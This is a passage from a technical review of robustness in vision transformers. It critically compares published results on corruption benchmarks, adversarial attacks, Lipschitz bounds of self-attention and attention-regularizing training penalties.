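This evidence is only correlational. The eigenvalue count and the noise both fall with depth, so either would also correlate with anything else that falls with depth. ResNet-50 also differs from ViT-S in its normalization, nonlinear functions and feature grid, which shrinks with depth. To show that grouping removes noise, an experiment would have to change the grouping and keep the rest of the network fixed. Even then, a weak response to noise wouldn't guarantee robustness, because the network might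 suppress useful detail just as much.

### Attention as a clustering step

The theoretical part of the argument is a proposition that self-attention has the form of a clustering step derived from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what matters. Let $X$ be a noisy input, $X'$ its clean version and $Z$ the compressed representation. The goal is to minimize

$$I(X,Z)-\beta\,I(Z,X'),$$

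where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes what $Z$ keeps of the noisy input, and the second rewards what it keeps of the clean one. The weight $\beta$ has to be greater than 1. $Z$ learns about $X'$ only through $X$, so it can't reveal more about $X'$ than about $X$, and with $\beta=1$ it would be optimal to throw everything away. Zhou and colleagues omit $\beta$ in the main text but include it in the proof.

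The clustering algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each data point $x_i$ partly to every cluster $c$, with more weight for clusters whose centre $\mu_c$ is near, and then moves each centre to the weighted average of the points. If the clusters are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance that matters is

$$(\mu_c-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-x_i)=\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-2\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i+x_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i.$$

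The proof assumes that the first term on the right is the same for every centre. The last term doesn't depend on the cluster at all. Both therefore cancel when the algorithm normalizes the weights, which leaves

$$p(c\mid i)=\frac{\exp(2\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(2\mu_{c'}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)},\qquad \mu_c^{\mathrm{new}}\propto\sum_i p(c\mid i)\,x_i.$$

This resembles attention, with the centres as keys, the transformed points $\Sigma^{-1}x_i$ as queries and the points themselves as values. The derivation also needs as many clusters as tokens, very little noise, and centres that a learned linear map can compute from the tokens. The published formula has an extra factor, the logarithm of each cluster's share of the points. That factor would make the weights negative and is probably an error, because the standard algorithm uses the share itself.

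Even under these assumptions, self-attention doesn't exactly match the clustering algorithm. The clustering step applies softmax over the clusters, so each input token's weights across the clusters add up to one. Ordinary attention applies softmax over the tokens being averaged, so the weights used to compute each output token add up to one. An input token can therefore get almost no weight in any output token, or nearly all the weight in all 196. The clustering algorithm also keeps regrouping the same data points, while each transformer block receives tokens changed by the previous block.

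Training adjusts a transformer's weights to classify images, so they may not take the values the proposition requires. The proposition makes it plausible that attention can group tokens, but it doesn't show that attention in a trained network does so, or that grouping makes the network robust.

### Evidence against more smoothing

If merging tokens makes a network robust, slowing the process down should do harm. *Transformer Meets Twicing* found the opposite in DeiT-Ti. It treats the growing similarity of tokens as a defect called over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging wipes out useful differences. Its remedy replaces the attention matrix $A$ with $2A-A^2$, so the output becomes

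$$AV+A(V-AV).$$

The expression in brackets is what the averaging removed. The network smooths this remainder and adds it back. If ordinary attention halves the strength of a pattern across the tokens, the new version keeps three quarters of it. After twelve such steps, with no residual connections to preserve the original, 0.02% of the pattern would remain under ordinary attention and about 3% under the new version.

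This change improved DeiT-Ti's results on all 15 corruptions, lowering mCE from 72.2 to 70.3, and raised clean accuracy from 72.0% to 72.6%. In a small FAN, mCE improved by only 0.2. These modest gains suggest that DeiT-Ti's attention already smooths too much.

*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* found a different problem in FAN-B-Hybrid, a larger FAN with convolutions in its early stages. Nearly all the tokens in its last layer attend to the same few tokens, and adding Gaussian noise to the image can completely change which tokens those are. By the variance formula above, attention this concentrated averages out little noise. The same concentration couldn't happen in the clustering step, because every input token has to distribute its full weight.

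The remedy included a training penalty on tokens with similar attention patterns. With the penalty alone, tokens kept most of their own information, their attention became much more stable under noise, and mCE fell from 46.1 to 44.4. Adding the adjustable local averaging described earlier lowered mCE to 43.7. The two changes together also lowered mCE from 54.4 to 51.9 for Swin-B and from 48.5 to 46.6 for DeiT-B. The penalty made the network more robust by making its tokens rely less on one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from merging tokens.

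### ResNet-50 and ViT-S with the same training

Zhou and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, using the same training recipe for both. They first improved ResNet-50 step by step. Each row of the table below adds one change to the row above, except the last, which is the transformer. ImageNet-C figures are average accuracy, and all figures except mCE are percentages.

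| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | Retention | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 51.1 | 76.7 |
| + DeiT's training recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8 | 50.1 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| + strided convolution | 80.2 | 52.1 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| ViT-S, DeiT's training recipe | 79.9 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 56.2 |

The final ResNet-50 (25 million weights) and ViT-S (22 million) have nearly the same clean accuracy, but ViT-S is 5.9 points more accurate on corrupted images. Clean accuracy and training therefore can't explain the whole difference. The gap between ViT-S and the original ResNet-50 is 19.2 points.

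Squeeze-and-excitation accounts for 6.2 points of ResNet-50's improvement, more than the gap that remains. It averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages to a small network, and multiplies each channel by a factor between 0 and 1 that is the same at every position. The processing at each position then depends on the whole image, as in self-attention, but positions don't exchange features according to how well they match. This dependence on the whole image may be part of what makes vision transformers robust.

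The size of this gain is uncertain, though. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison lists a ResNet-50 with the same 79.0% clean accuracy as the second row but 50.6% on ImageNet-C, and they do not say which of the changes this model includes. The last change to ResNet-50 is also hard to explain if robustness simply comes from averaging. It replaced average pooling with learned filters for shrinking the grid, and accuracy on corrupted images rose by two points.

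Zhou and colleagues suggest that self-attention may explain the remaining gap. But the two networks differ in much more than their token mixers, including their patch embedding, normalization and grid shape. ConvNeXt is a better comparison because it has more in common with a transformer.

### Swin, DeiT and ConvNeXt on corrupted images

DeiT lets every token attend to the whole image, Swin restricts attention to windows, and ConvNeXt mixes tokens with 7 by 7 depthwise convolutions. The table compares two sizes of each. The ImageNet-C figure for ConvNeXt-B comes from *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) because Zhou and colleagues report two different values for it, 61.7% and 63.6%.

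| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.9 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| Swin-T | 28 | 81.3 | 55.4 | 68.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 82.1 | 59.1 | 72.0 |
| DeiT-B | 89 | 81.8 | 62.7 | 76.7 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 83.5 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 75.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that global self-attention keeps an advantage over the best convolutional networks, and point out that DeiT-S has 24% fewer weights than ConvNeXt-T. On ImageNet-C, however, the two designs are practically tied. DeiT-S leads only in retention rate, by 0.7 points, while ConvNeXt-T classifies more of the corrupted images correctly (59.1% against 58.1%). The two networks need about the same computation per image. At the larger size, ConvNeXt again has slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower retention.

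ConvNeXt-B and DeiT-B are also about equally robust to noise, where a filter should help most. Averaged over Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy is 65.2% and DeiT-B's is 63.8%. Both keep about 78% of their clean accuracy, so a network can evidently resist noise just as well without self-attention.

Global attention does better on Cityscapes-C, a set of corrupted street scenes in which the network must label every pixel. DeiT-S scores 55.4% and ConvNeXt-T 54.2%, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, although ConvNeXt-T leads by three points on clean scenes. But DeiT-S is only 1.5 to 4.5 points ahead on the four kinds of noise. Its largest leads are 16 points on snow and 10 on glass blur, while ConvNeXt-T leads by 10 on fog. A noise filter would not obviously produce this pattern. DeiT-S also uses a decoder from another segmentation network,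 SETR, which may affect the comparison.

Swin is clearly the weakest of the three designs on corrupted images, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its windowed attention. Softmax makes the attention weights in each window add up to one, so a token in a window of empty background still has to attend to something there and may pick up irrelevant features. With global attention, it could attend to other parts of the image. ConvNeXt's better results fit this explanation, because it also mixes tokens only locally but without this softmax constraint.

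They would also fit a different explanation. Swin starts with self-attention on a fine 56 by 56 grid, and in DeiT-Ti, attention on finer grids harmed corruption robustness more clearly than windows did. Swin's weakness could therefore come from this fine-grid attention rather than from its windows. Testing the two separately would help decide between the explanations.

### The fully attentional block

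Zhou and colleagues see self-attention heads as separate information bottlenecks, each focusing on different parts of an object. The channel processing must then combine the heads' outputs. An ordinary MLP does this with the same weights for every image and without comparing positions. A FAN block keeps the self-attention between tokens but makes the channel processing depend on the whole image.

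Their first version computes attention between channels. Let $Z$ hold the tokens after self-attention, with $d$ rows for the channels and $n$ columns for the positions. The block computes

$$\mathrm{CA}(Z)=\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W'_QZ)(W'_KZ)^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\mathrm{MLP}(Z).$$

The maps $W'_Q$ and $W'_K$ give each channel a query and a key, each a list of $n$ numbers showing how strongly the channel responds at each position. Two channels get a high score when the query of one and the key of the other are strong at the same positions. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and each output channel is a weighted average of the channels the MLP produces. Zhou and colleagues expect this to combine related channels and isolate irrelevant ones.

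This version takes a lot of compute because it needs a score for every pair of channels. A FAN-S has 384 channels and so needs 147,456 scores, compared with 38,416 for attention between 196 tokens. Networks that shrink their grid usually add channels as they do so, which increases the number of scores in later stages. Softmax also divides a fixed total weight among the channels, so most of them get very little.

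The efficient version needs only one score per channel:

$$\mathrm{ECA}(Z)=\mathrm{Sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{(W'_Q\,\sigma(Z))\,\sigma(\bar Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\odot\mathrm{MLP}(Z).$$

The network averages all the channels at each position to get $\bar Z$, a set of $n$ numbers, one per position, that Zhou and colleagues call the token prototype. It applies a softmax over positions, written $\sigma$, to the prototype and to each channel. The learned map $W'_Q$ then recombines the channels, and the network takes the dot product of each result with the prototype. A sigmoid turns each dot product into a factor between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the matching channel of the MLP's output by this factor, and the symbol $\odot$ means that the factor is the same at every position in the channel.

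Unlike softmax, the sigmoid can leave many channels strong at once. But the efficient version rescales channels and no longer averages them together, as attention normally would. It works much like squeeze-and-excitation, except that its scaling factors depend on where a channel is active as well as how strongly. In a network that uses it, only the mixing between tokens is still attention in the usual sense.

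### Does the channel processing need attention?

The table compares the kinds of channel processing in a network with the same depth and width as ViT-S. The first row is ViT-S with an ordinary MLP.

| Channel processing | Clean | ImageNet-C | Retention | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | 79.9 | 58.1 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| Channel attention | 81.3 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 51.4 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2 | 62.0 | 76.4 | 50.0 |
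| Efficient channel attention | 82.5 | 64.6 | 78.3 | 47.7 |

Squeeze-and-excitation does at least as well as full channel attention and uses about half the memory, so the extra robustness doesn't depend on attention between channels. All three designs adjust the channels using information from the whole image, and that seems to be enough for most of the gain.

The efficient version is 2.6 points better than squeeze-and-excitation on ImageNet-C, but the comparison may not be fair. When Zhou and colleagues compare FANs with other networks, they add a depthwise convolution inside the MLP, learned scaling of the residual branches, and two final blocks that collect information into the class token. The efficient version in the table has exactly the same clean accuracy and mCE as the finished FAN-S-ViT, so it probably includes these extras. If the other versions don't, the convolution could explain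 much of the lead, since it alone cut DeiT-Ti's mCE by six points in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

The FAN block also made other designs more robust, raising ImageNet-C accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7% in ViT-S, from 55.4% to 59.4% in Swin-T and from 59.1% to 60.8% in ConvNeXt-T. Swin-T improved the most even though it kept its windowed attention, so a model can become more robust without giving up windows. The ConvNeXt version appears to be a hybrid, with convolutions in the first two stages and FAN blocks after that. If so, it gained both self-attention and the new channel processing, but its accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

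The finished FANs were very robust to corruption for their size. FAN-T-ViT, with 7 million weights, scores 57.5% on ImageNet-C, almost as much as DeiT-S with 22 million. FAN-S-ViT has an mCE of 47.7, better than the 49.4 that Mao and colleagues report for RVT-S-plus. The largest hybrid, pretrained on ImageNet-22K, reached an mCE of 35.8. This was a record at the time, but CAFormer has since outperformed these networks.

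### Training with a label for every patch

Zhao and colleagues made FANs more robust by changing the training and leaving the architecture almost the same. They first trained one FAN as a labeller. It learned to predict the image's class from the average of its patch tokens as well as from the class token, and its patch tokens then picked out the object even though the training used no object outlines. While a second FAN, the student, was training, the labeller provided a class label for each patch, and the student learned from these labels together with the ordinary image label.

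The labeller receives images with only geometric changes, such as flips and rotations, while the student receives the same images with altered colours, erased areas or parts of other images mixed in. The student therefore learns to match the labels of clean patches even when its own patches are damaged. When the labeller also received the heavily altered images, the small student's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 65.5% to 64.9%, close to the 64.7% of the original FAN-S-Hybrid.

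Patch labels raised the larger models' accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 66.4% to 68.2% for FAN-B-Hybrid and from 68.3% to 68.8% for FAN-L-Hybrid. With a different labeller, FAN-L-Hybrid reached 69.2%. Accuracy rose more on the unusual photographs of ImageNet-A, from 41.8% to 46.1% for the largest model.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the quality of the labels to the way self-attention groups tokens. However, the small model scored 65.8% on ImageNet-C with either a convolutional labeller or the best FAN labeller. The two larger models did about a point better with FAN labellers, even though the convolutional labeller had over 400 million weights and the largest FAN labeller had 77 million. Self-attention may produce better patch labels for its size, but networks without it can also produce useful ones.

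One comparison also helps to separate FAN's robustness from its clean accuracy. LV-ViT-S, a plain vision transformer trained on labels from a convolutional network, has the same number of weights as the original FAN-S-Hybrid and nearly the same clean accuracy (83.3% against 83.5%). On ImageNet-C, however, it scores 59.7%, against 64.7% for the FAN. Both models use self-attention throughout their later blocks, so the five-point difference must come from other parts of the design or from the training.

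### FANs under attack

Zhou and colleagues studied corruptions but not adversarial attacks. Other papers have reported attacks on FANs after standard training, with mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' comparison with RVT, Swin and ConViT, FAN-B had the best mCE but the lowest accuracy under every attack.

Two papers that modify self-attention tested small FANs alongside plain vision transformers. *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Teo and Nguyen, 2024) used symmetric attention, in which queries and keys are the same, in both networks. The table shows accuracy before the two papers' modifications.

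| Source | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformer Meets Twicing* | DeiT-Ti | 72.0 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| *Transformer Meets Twicing* | FAN | 77.1 | 33.8 | 11.9 |
| Teo and Nguyen | ViT-Ti, symmetric | 70.4 | 23.4 | 5.0 |
| Teo and Nguyen | FAN-Ti, symmetric | 77.9 | 32.0 | 2.9 |

FAN is more accurate under FGSM in both papers, but under PGD it is more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. The PGD figures are unreliable because both papers used 20 steps of size 0.15. If colour values run from 0 to 1, each step is about 38/255, nearly ten times the limit of 4/255 in *Transformer Meets Twicing*. Steps that large keep jumping across the permitted range instead of converging on a change that fools the model. This may be why DeiT-Ti has 8.2% accuracy here but 6.2% in Mao and colleagues' test, which used five steps of size 1/255.

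*Transformer Meets Twicing* also used the SPSA attack, which estimates the gradient by querying the network, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. FAN scored 67.2% and DeiT-Ti 66.4%, a much smaller gap than on clean images. FAN kept 87% of its clean accuracy and DeiT-Ti kept 92%.

Medewar and Kavitkar (2023), in *Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?*, compared six FANs with DeiT-S on 1,000 images. They don't state their epsilon. The figures below are attack success rates, so lower is better. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly, and MiM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.

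| Network | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | BIM, 10 steps | MiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 38.3 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 91.6 |
| FAN-S-ViT | 36.9 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 91.2 |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 34.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 91.7 |
| FAN-B-ViT | 31.9 | 89.4 | 72.6 | 81.3 |

Medewar and Kavitkar conclude that FANs are harder to attack. But the small FANs, which are similar in size to DeiT-S, do slightly better than it under PGD and worse under BIM, and sampling error could account for a point or two. Only FAN-B-ViT is more robust than DeiT-S under all four attacks, and it has more than twice as many weights. Medewar and Kavitkar also used MiM to make adversarial images on DeiT-S and tested them on the six FANs, and every image that fooled DeiT-S fooled all of them.

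Adding channel attention to a convolutional network has no consistent effect on adversarial robustness. *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2021) added CBAM, a module that reweights both channels and positions, to ResNet-50. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the modified network was less robust than the original on CIFAR-10 but more robust on CIFAR-100.

A noise filter could help against corruption but still fail against an attack. Like average pooling, it partly cancels errors that are independent across patches, but an attacker can push every patch in the same direction.

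## How attention responds to small worst-case changes

The Lipschitz constant limits how far even the most damaging change to an input can move the output. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. In other words, $K$ is the most the output can move per unit of change in the input. For a smooth function it is the steepest slope anywhere, so $\tanh$ has a finite constant and the exponential function has none. For a matrix it is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector.

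*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that these constants multiply when one layer follows another and add when a network sums two outputs. Either result is an upper limit. Each half of a transformer block adds its output to its input, so a half with constant $L$ can enlarge a change by a factor of at most $1+L$. DeiT has 24 such halves. If $L$ were 0.5 in each, the upper limit for all 24 together would be a factor of almost 17,000.

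### Why ordinary attention has no finite constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Changing a token changes the value it contributes to the average, as it would with fixed weights, but it also changes the weights, and this second effect can be arbitrarily large.

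The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the query, key and value weights are all 1. Token $i$ then gives token $j$ a weight $P_{ij}$ proportional to $\exp(x_ix_j)$, and its output is $f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$. The slope of this output in the token's own input is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = P_{ii} + \mathrm{Var}_i + x_iP_{ii}(x_i-f_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the tokens under the weights $P_{ij}$. Fixed averaging would give only the first term. The variance appears because the token's query changes, and the last term appears because its key changes. If $x_i=0$, the last term vanishes and every score is zero, so all $N$ tokens get equal weight. The slope is then $1/N$ plus the ordinary variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

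Take three tokens with values $(0, c, -c)$. Their mean is 0 and their variance is $2c^2/3$, so the slope of the first output in its own input is

$$\frac13+\frac{2c^2}{3}.$$

This is 1 when $c=1$ and 67 when $c=10$. Averaging with fixed equal weights gives 1/3 in both cases.

With $c=10$, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 doubles the weight on the token at 10, from 33% to 66%, and cuts the weight on the token at −10 to 9%. The output jumps from 0 to about 5.8, whereas fixed averaging would move it by 0.03. But once the first token reaches 1, the token at 10 has 99.99% of the weight, and the slope of the output has dropped to about 0.009. The Lipschitz constant reflects only the steepest slope, so it doesn't show that attention barely responds to small changes near some inputs.

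### Layer normalization and the meaning of a large bound

In a vision transformer, layer normalization rescales every token before attention. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalized token with $D$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt D$, which is 13.9 in DeiT-Ti and 27.7 in DeiT-B. This limits how far apart the tokens can be. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but that this helps little if the constant is huge.

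*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) found that, for bounded tokens, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, times a factor that depends on the weights and the tokens' magnitude. The square root is 14 for a 14 by 14 grid and 56 for a 56 by 56 grid. This fits the fragility of the DeiT-Ti variants with fine grids, although they also differed in weights and patch size.

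To change a prediction, an attacker must close the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. If that gap is $m$ and $K$ bounds how fast it can shrink per unit of input change, no change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the prediction. A small $K$ therefore guarantees some robustness, but a large $K$ only weakens the guarantee and doesn't show that an attack will succeed. For example, multiplying all the class scores by ten makes $K$ ten times larger but doesn't change which inputs are adversarial.

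Bounds for whole networks are also loose because they multiply the worst case of each layer. A real change grows that much only if it reaches every layer in the direction that layer amplifies most.

### Penalizing the largest singular values

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, looked for a bound that holds only near a given image, since an attacker can't move far from it. For an attention layer that receives the tokens $X_0$, and for changes of length up to $\delta_0$, their bound is

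$$K \le N(N+1)\,(\|X_0\|_F+\delta_0)^2\,\|W^V\|\left(\|W^Q\|\,\|W^K\|+1\right).$$

Here $\|X_0\|_F$ is the overall length of all $N$ tokens taken together, and $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of a weight matrix. As an estimate, the bound is far too high. For 197 normalized tokens of 768 entries, as in DeiT-B, the factors in front of the weights already multiply to almost six billion. Its use is to identify something that training can control, the singular values of the query, key and value matrices. SpecFormer adds the squares of these to the training loss, for every head and layer:

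$$\lambda\sum\left[\sigma_{\max}^2(W^Q)+\sigma_{\max}^2(W^K)+\sigma_{\max}^2(W^V)\right].$$

A quick approximation of the singular values reduces the computation needed. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as for a plain vision transformer, or 2.5 times as long when both use adversarial training.

The table shows accuracy in percent for a ViT-B trained without and with the penalty, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Hu and colleagues attacked the models with two-step PGD at 2/255 after standard training and with 20-step PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training.

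| Training and dataset | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 93.0 → 96.5 | 31.9 → 52.9 | 9.1 → 10.4 |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 → 85.7 | 14.1 → 27.5 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
| Standard, Imagenette | 98.4 → 99.8 | 52.6 → 58.4 | 11.6 → 20.0 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 82.7 → 87.2 | 52.7 → 52.6 | 48.3 → 48.8 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 61.2 → 54.9 | 30.2 → 27.7 | 26.1 → 22.8 |
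| Adversarial, Imagenette | 91.4 → 89.8 | 67.4 → 64.8 | 64.4 → 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with standard training, the penalty raises accuracy by 21 points under two-step PGD but by only 1.3 under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, it makes ViT-B less robust on two of the three datasets but raises the AutoAttack accuracy of DeiT-S and ConViT-S on all three, by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The average gain over the three adversarially trained models is half a point. The results for smaller models are hard to use because some have much higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. An adversarially trained ViT-S, for instance, scores 46.3% under AutoAttack and 35.5% under PGD on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the two tests had different settings.

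Part of the gain after standard training may come from a weak baseline, since the penalty also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.5 points. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a ViT-B that already reached 91.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The penalty lowered that model's clean accuracy by a point and raised its accuracy at 2/255 from 27.5% to 28.1% under four-step PGD and from 2.1% to 3.1% under AutoAttack.

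Another approach changes the attention formula so that its Lipschitz constant is finite for all inputs. Kim and colleagues do this with L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key and computes both with the same matrix. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, so they can't produce a large variance. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary attention with L2 attention and two other Lipschitz designs, using adversarially trained ViT-B models on ImageNet. One of these two scores tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, and the other divides the scores by a measure of the size of the inputs.

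| Attention | Clean | CW, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary, with singular value penalty | 62.3 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| L2 | 51.2 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 45.0 | 18.9 | 20.8 |
| Normalized scores | 30.9 | 11.5 | 14.0 |

All three Lipschitz designs have lower accuracy than ordinary attention on both clean and attacked images. L2 attention keeps about the same share of its clean accuracy under PGD (53%) as ordinary attention, so its lower accuracy under attack comes mainly from its lower clean accuracy. The comparison may be somewhat unfair if these models started from weights pretrained with ordinary attention. Even so, the results don't suggest that a finite Lipschitz constant makes a vision transformer more robust in practice.

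### How the shape of attention affects its sensitivity

The SpecFormer bound ignores where the attention goes. Yudin and colleagues include it. In their bound, the slope of an attention layer at tokens $X$ is at most

$$\|W^V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M(p_i)\|\right),\qquad M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

Here $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, $p_i$ is its row for token $i$, and $A$ combines the query and key maps. The term $\|P\|$ accounts for changes in the values while the weights stay fixed. The other term accounts for changes in the weights, because $M(p)$ is the derivative of softmax. The variance in Kim and colleagues' proof also comes from $M(p)$, since $x^{\top}M(p)x$ is the variance of the entries of $x$ under the weights $p$.

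The size of $M(p)$ depends on how a token divides its attention. It is 0 if the token attends to only one token, 1/197 (about 0.005) if it attends equally to all 197, and at its maximum of 1/2 if it attends equally to two. Attention weights are therefore easiest to shift when two tokens share the attention equally, and hardest to shift when the attention is spread evenly over all tokens or falls on only one.

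Yudin and colleagues turned this into a training penalty called JaSMin. One version pushes every row of attention weights towards either extreme, while the other pushes each token's attention to spread over at least $k$ tokens. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B on CIFAR-100 after standard training, averaged over three random seeds, with all attacks at 2/255.

| Penalty | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
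|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 46.6 | 27.5 | 2.1 |
| Singular values | 90.1 | 44.9 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| JaSMin, either extreme | 88.8 | 48.3 | 32.6 | 3.6 |
| JaSMin, spread over 10 tokens | 91.1 | 48.9 | 30.3 | 2.5 |

JaSMin helps more than the singular value penalty under PGD, but the model still misclassifies nearly every image under AutoAttack. On Imagenette, the best version raised AutoAttack accuracy from 6.9% to 12.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Some of the PGD gain may be misleading because little gradient passes through the attention weights where softmax is close to either extreme, which gives a gradient attack less information about how to change them.

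Concentrated attention also has a weakness that $M(p)$ doesn't capture. If all 197 tokens attend only to the same token, the attention weights barely respond to small changes, but any change to that token's value reaches every output at full strength. In this case $\|P\|$ is $\sqrt{197}$, or about 14, compared with 1 when attention is uniform.

### Spreading attention and attracting it

The theoretical argument in *PatchGuard* for spreading attention is incomplete because it gives only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs. A higher upper limit doesn't mean that the attacker needs a larger change.

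A comparison of groups of brain scans linked widely spread attention to lower vulnerability, both in a model with standard training and in an adversarially trained one. The scans could also differ in other ways. An ablation avoids this problem by changing the attention itself, using a penalty during adversarial training that moves weight towards tokens receiving less than an equal share.

The scores below are AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal example, so guessing gives 50%. MVTec contains photographs of industrial products, and BraTS contains brain scans. The attack is 1,000-step PGD at 8/255.

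| Strength of penalty | MVTec, clean | MVTec, attacked | BraTS, clean | BraTS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3 | 60.7 | 95.2 | 72.0 |
| 1 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 94.3 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 86.2 | 70.1 | 92.8 | 81.2 |
| 5 | 80.1 | 64.1 | 82.5 | 73.2 |

In the ablation, a penalty of strength 1 raised the score under attack by 8 to 13 points on all four datasets, for both detecting and locating anomalies. With the penalty, AutoAttack gave almost the same MVTec score as PGD (70.8%), so the result doesn't depend on a weak attack. This is the best evidence that the shape of attention matters after adversarial training, but it comes from anomaly detection, where the model has to judge each patch. Spreading attention might do more harm in a classifier that has to pick out one object among 1,000 classes.

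Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied a different kind of attacker, who can change one small square of the image in any way but can't alter the rest. They showed that such a patch can draw the attention of most other tokens to itself. The rest of the image then has little effect on the model's output, and accuracy can fall to nearly zero. With the patch in a corner, the vision transformers they tested were considerably less robust than a ResNet-50, although they note that a patch in the centre might do more harm to a convolutional network.

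Ordinary gradient attacks can miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in several vision transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the total gradient therefore mostly changes what a patch contributes and has little effect on how much attention the patch gets. This may have led some early tests to overestimate vision transformers' robustness to patches.

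Large query and key weights make it easier for a token to attract attention, because they amplify small differences between tokens. The largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix in the first layer was 0.8 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. This amplification is a reason to penalize large singular values, but they don't predict robustness on their own. DeiT-B had larger values than ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it resisted the patches better.

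The two accounts are compatible. In PatchGuard's experiments, attention spread over many patches makes the output depend less on any one of them. The patch attack works by undoing that spread. Global attention allows both because every token can attend to every patch. Windowed attention would limit how many tokens can attend to a patch within one block, which is another reason to doubt that restricting attention always makes a model easier to attack.

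### Changes inside attention and MLP blocks

An MLP does have a finite Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of the largest singular values of its two matrices and the steepest slope of GELU, about 1.13. The layer-by-layer measurements in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* don't show adversarial changes growing mainly in the attention blocks, although theory alone might suggest they would.

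The experiment used a ViT-B and 500 pairs of clean and attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes. The attack altered each image until its class token resembled that of a chosen target image. In each layer, features were ranked by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each feature matters to the result. The top features for the attacked image that were not among the top features for the clean one were then counted.

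When each list contained the top 2% of features, the share of such features reached 60% to 70% in the later layers, then fell sharply at the very end. It rose earlier and further in MLP blocks than in attention blocks.

A second measure compared the direction of each token's vector between the clean and attacked images. The MLP outputs began to diverge in the middle layers, but the attention outputs diverged especially strongly in the last three. The sums after the residual connections stayed more similar, probably because they still carried much of the original signal.

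Neither measure shows which half of the block causes the damage. The MLP processes tokens that attention has already changed, and comparing directions ignores the size of each output. An output much smaller than the residual signal can change direction a lot and still have little effect. A better test would be to replace one block's attacked output with its clean output and check whether the prediction recovers. Still, if much of the growth happens in the MLPs, that would help explain why penalizing only the attention matrices gains so little.

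### Subtracting one attention map from another

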